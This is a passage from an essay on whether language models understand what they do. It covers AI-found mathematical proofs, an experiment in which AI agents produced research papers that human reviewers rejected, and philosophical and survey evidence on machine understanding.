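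Whether that amounts to understanding is less clear. Lean checks that each step follows from earlier ones, not whether whoever wrote the proof sees why the theorem is true. In 1976 Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved that four colours are enough for any map, using a computer to check well over a thousand cases. Nobody credited the computer with understanding the theorem, and the mathematician William Thurston later wrote that many colleagues were dissatisfied because they wanted to understand the proof as well as know the answer. Unlike that computer, today's models chose the method of proof themselves. To test whether a model understands its proof, mathematicians could ask it which assumption the proof depends on most, what fails without that assumption, and whether the method solves a related problem. These questions apply Hills's and Grimm's tests to mathematics, and the model's answers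 would be better evidence of understanding than the proof alone.

Mathematicians have mostly discussed what the proofs mean for their own understanding. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website about Paul Erdős's problems, had cited Erdős's unit distance conjecture as an example of how little people know about some basic questions. An OpenAI model disproved it a month later, and The Decoder reports that he hadn't expected this so soon. One mathematician told Fortune (2026) that the change was "very unsettling", especially for junior colleagues. In Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026), Akshay Venkatesh worries that mathematicians will lose direct experience of understanding mathematics. According to The Decoder, Terence Tao warns that proofs may arrive faster than people can digest them. He thinks mathematicians will still have to decide which results matter.

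The models may be weaker at that sort of decision. The Algorithmic Bridge quotes Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, as saying that the company's Astra model isn't building new branches of mathematics. But most mathematicians don't either, and they understand the existing ones.

### Problems without a clear test of success

Developers can train models on problems whose answers are either right or wrong, such as whether a proof is valid. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between models' performance on such tasks and on open-ended ones. Their main evidence comes from an experiment in which Kapoor and Narayanan took part.

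Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, took the research questions of two unpublished AI papers and gave each to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with six days, $3,000 of model use and extra computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then reviewed the agents' papers as they would conference submissions. One paper scored 2 out of 6 and the other 1, both clear rejections.

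The agents did all the engineering without help. Their first ideas resembled those of the human researchers, but they rejected them after testing them on small or artificial datasets. Both agents abandoned their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of their money for model use unspent. They asked AI reviewers for comments dozens of times. The AI reviewers never accepted the papers and pointed out many of the faults that human reviewers later found, but the agents mostly responded by adding caveats. As with the bad rhyme that GPT-4o could recognise but not avoid, the system could identify what was wrong with the research but failed to act on it.

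Two papers are a small sample, and the reviewers had their own preferred answers and knew that an AI had written the papers. A second run of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol and different software failed in nearly all the same ways, so the first agent's software probably wasn't the cause. One of the models released since, GPT-6.2 Astra, has a similar reputation. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, writes that it solves extremely hard problems but has great trouble working out what the user wants.

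The failures are closer to what Brian Cantwell Smith called a lack of judgment, and they aren't clearly failures to understand AI research. Many graduate students understand their field and still choose a poor dataset or give up on a good idea too early. But an agent that treats a tiny experiment as enough to refute a hypothesis has also misjudged what the evidence shows, and Khalifa would count that against its understanding.

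### Denial, assertion and several kinds of understanding

Some writers deny outright that language models understand. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* quotes the journalist Tyler Austin Harper, who wrote that they "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, and the novelist Cory Doctorow, who calls AI a "word guessing program". Showing that language models cannot understand would take an argument about every possible model, and describing their output as guessed words doesn't provide one. At the other extreme, Cappelen and Dever hold that language models literally understand, believe and want things. They infer this mainly from what the models do in conversation. The mistakes with definitions, and the mismatch between how Claude adds numbers and how it says it does, show that this inference is risky.

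*Language Models Model Language* (2025) objects that linguists who deny that language models understand rely on standards from their own theories, such as grounded meaning. But the paper's own view, that language is nothing more than the totality of texts, is just as much a theory.

Queloz and Beckmann give a practical reason not to avoid the word "understanding" altogether. A doctor with a puzzling patient has to decide whether to trust a model's diagnosis. Knowing that the model multiplies matrices doesn't help, and a high test score isn't enough because this case is unusual. The doctor needs to know whether the model's answer depends on how the disease causes the symptoms or on a superficial resemblance to other cases. Queloz and Beckmann think this amounts to asking whether the model understands the disease, whatever word the doctor uses. They are right that the distinction matters, but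 a sceptic can agree and still reserve "understanding" for something more, such as conscious grasp or responsibility for the diagnosis.

Experts were divided on machine understanding before the recent models existed. In a 2022 survey by Julian Michael and colleagues, 51 per cent of 480 researchers in language technology agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. In a 2020 survey of philosophers, about two thirds said that Searle's Chinese room doesn't understand Chinese, and fewer than one in five said that it does. Both surveys predate ChatGPT, so they show what people thought about the principle, not about the models of 2026.

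Melanie Mitchell and the complexity scientist David Krakauer discussed the 2022 result in their 2023 essay *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*, and suggested that the two sides may be describing different kinds of understanding. People rely on concepts and on ideas of cause and effect, which let them learn from a few examples. Language models find statistical patterns in more text than any person could read. Mitchell and Krakauer expected models to do better on problems that depend on a huge stock of recorded knowledge, and people to do better where knowledge is limited but causes are strong. They called for a science to study these kinds of understanding and how to combine them.

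The idea that there are several kinds of understanding has held up better than the original way of dividing them. Claude's diagnosis depended on an internal representation of a disease and its symptoms, which is close to the kind of understanding originally attributed only to people, and the proofs of 2026 went beyond recorded knowledge. The models' weaknesses now seem to depend less on whether a problem involves causes than on whether anyone can check the answer.
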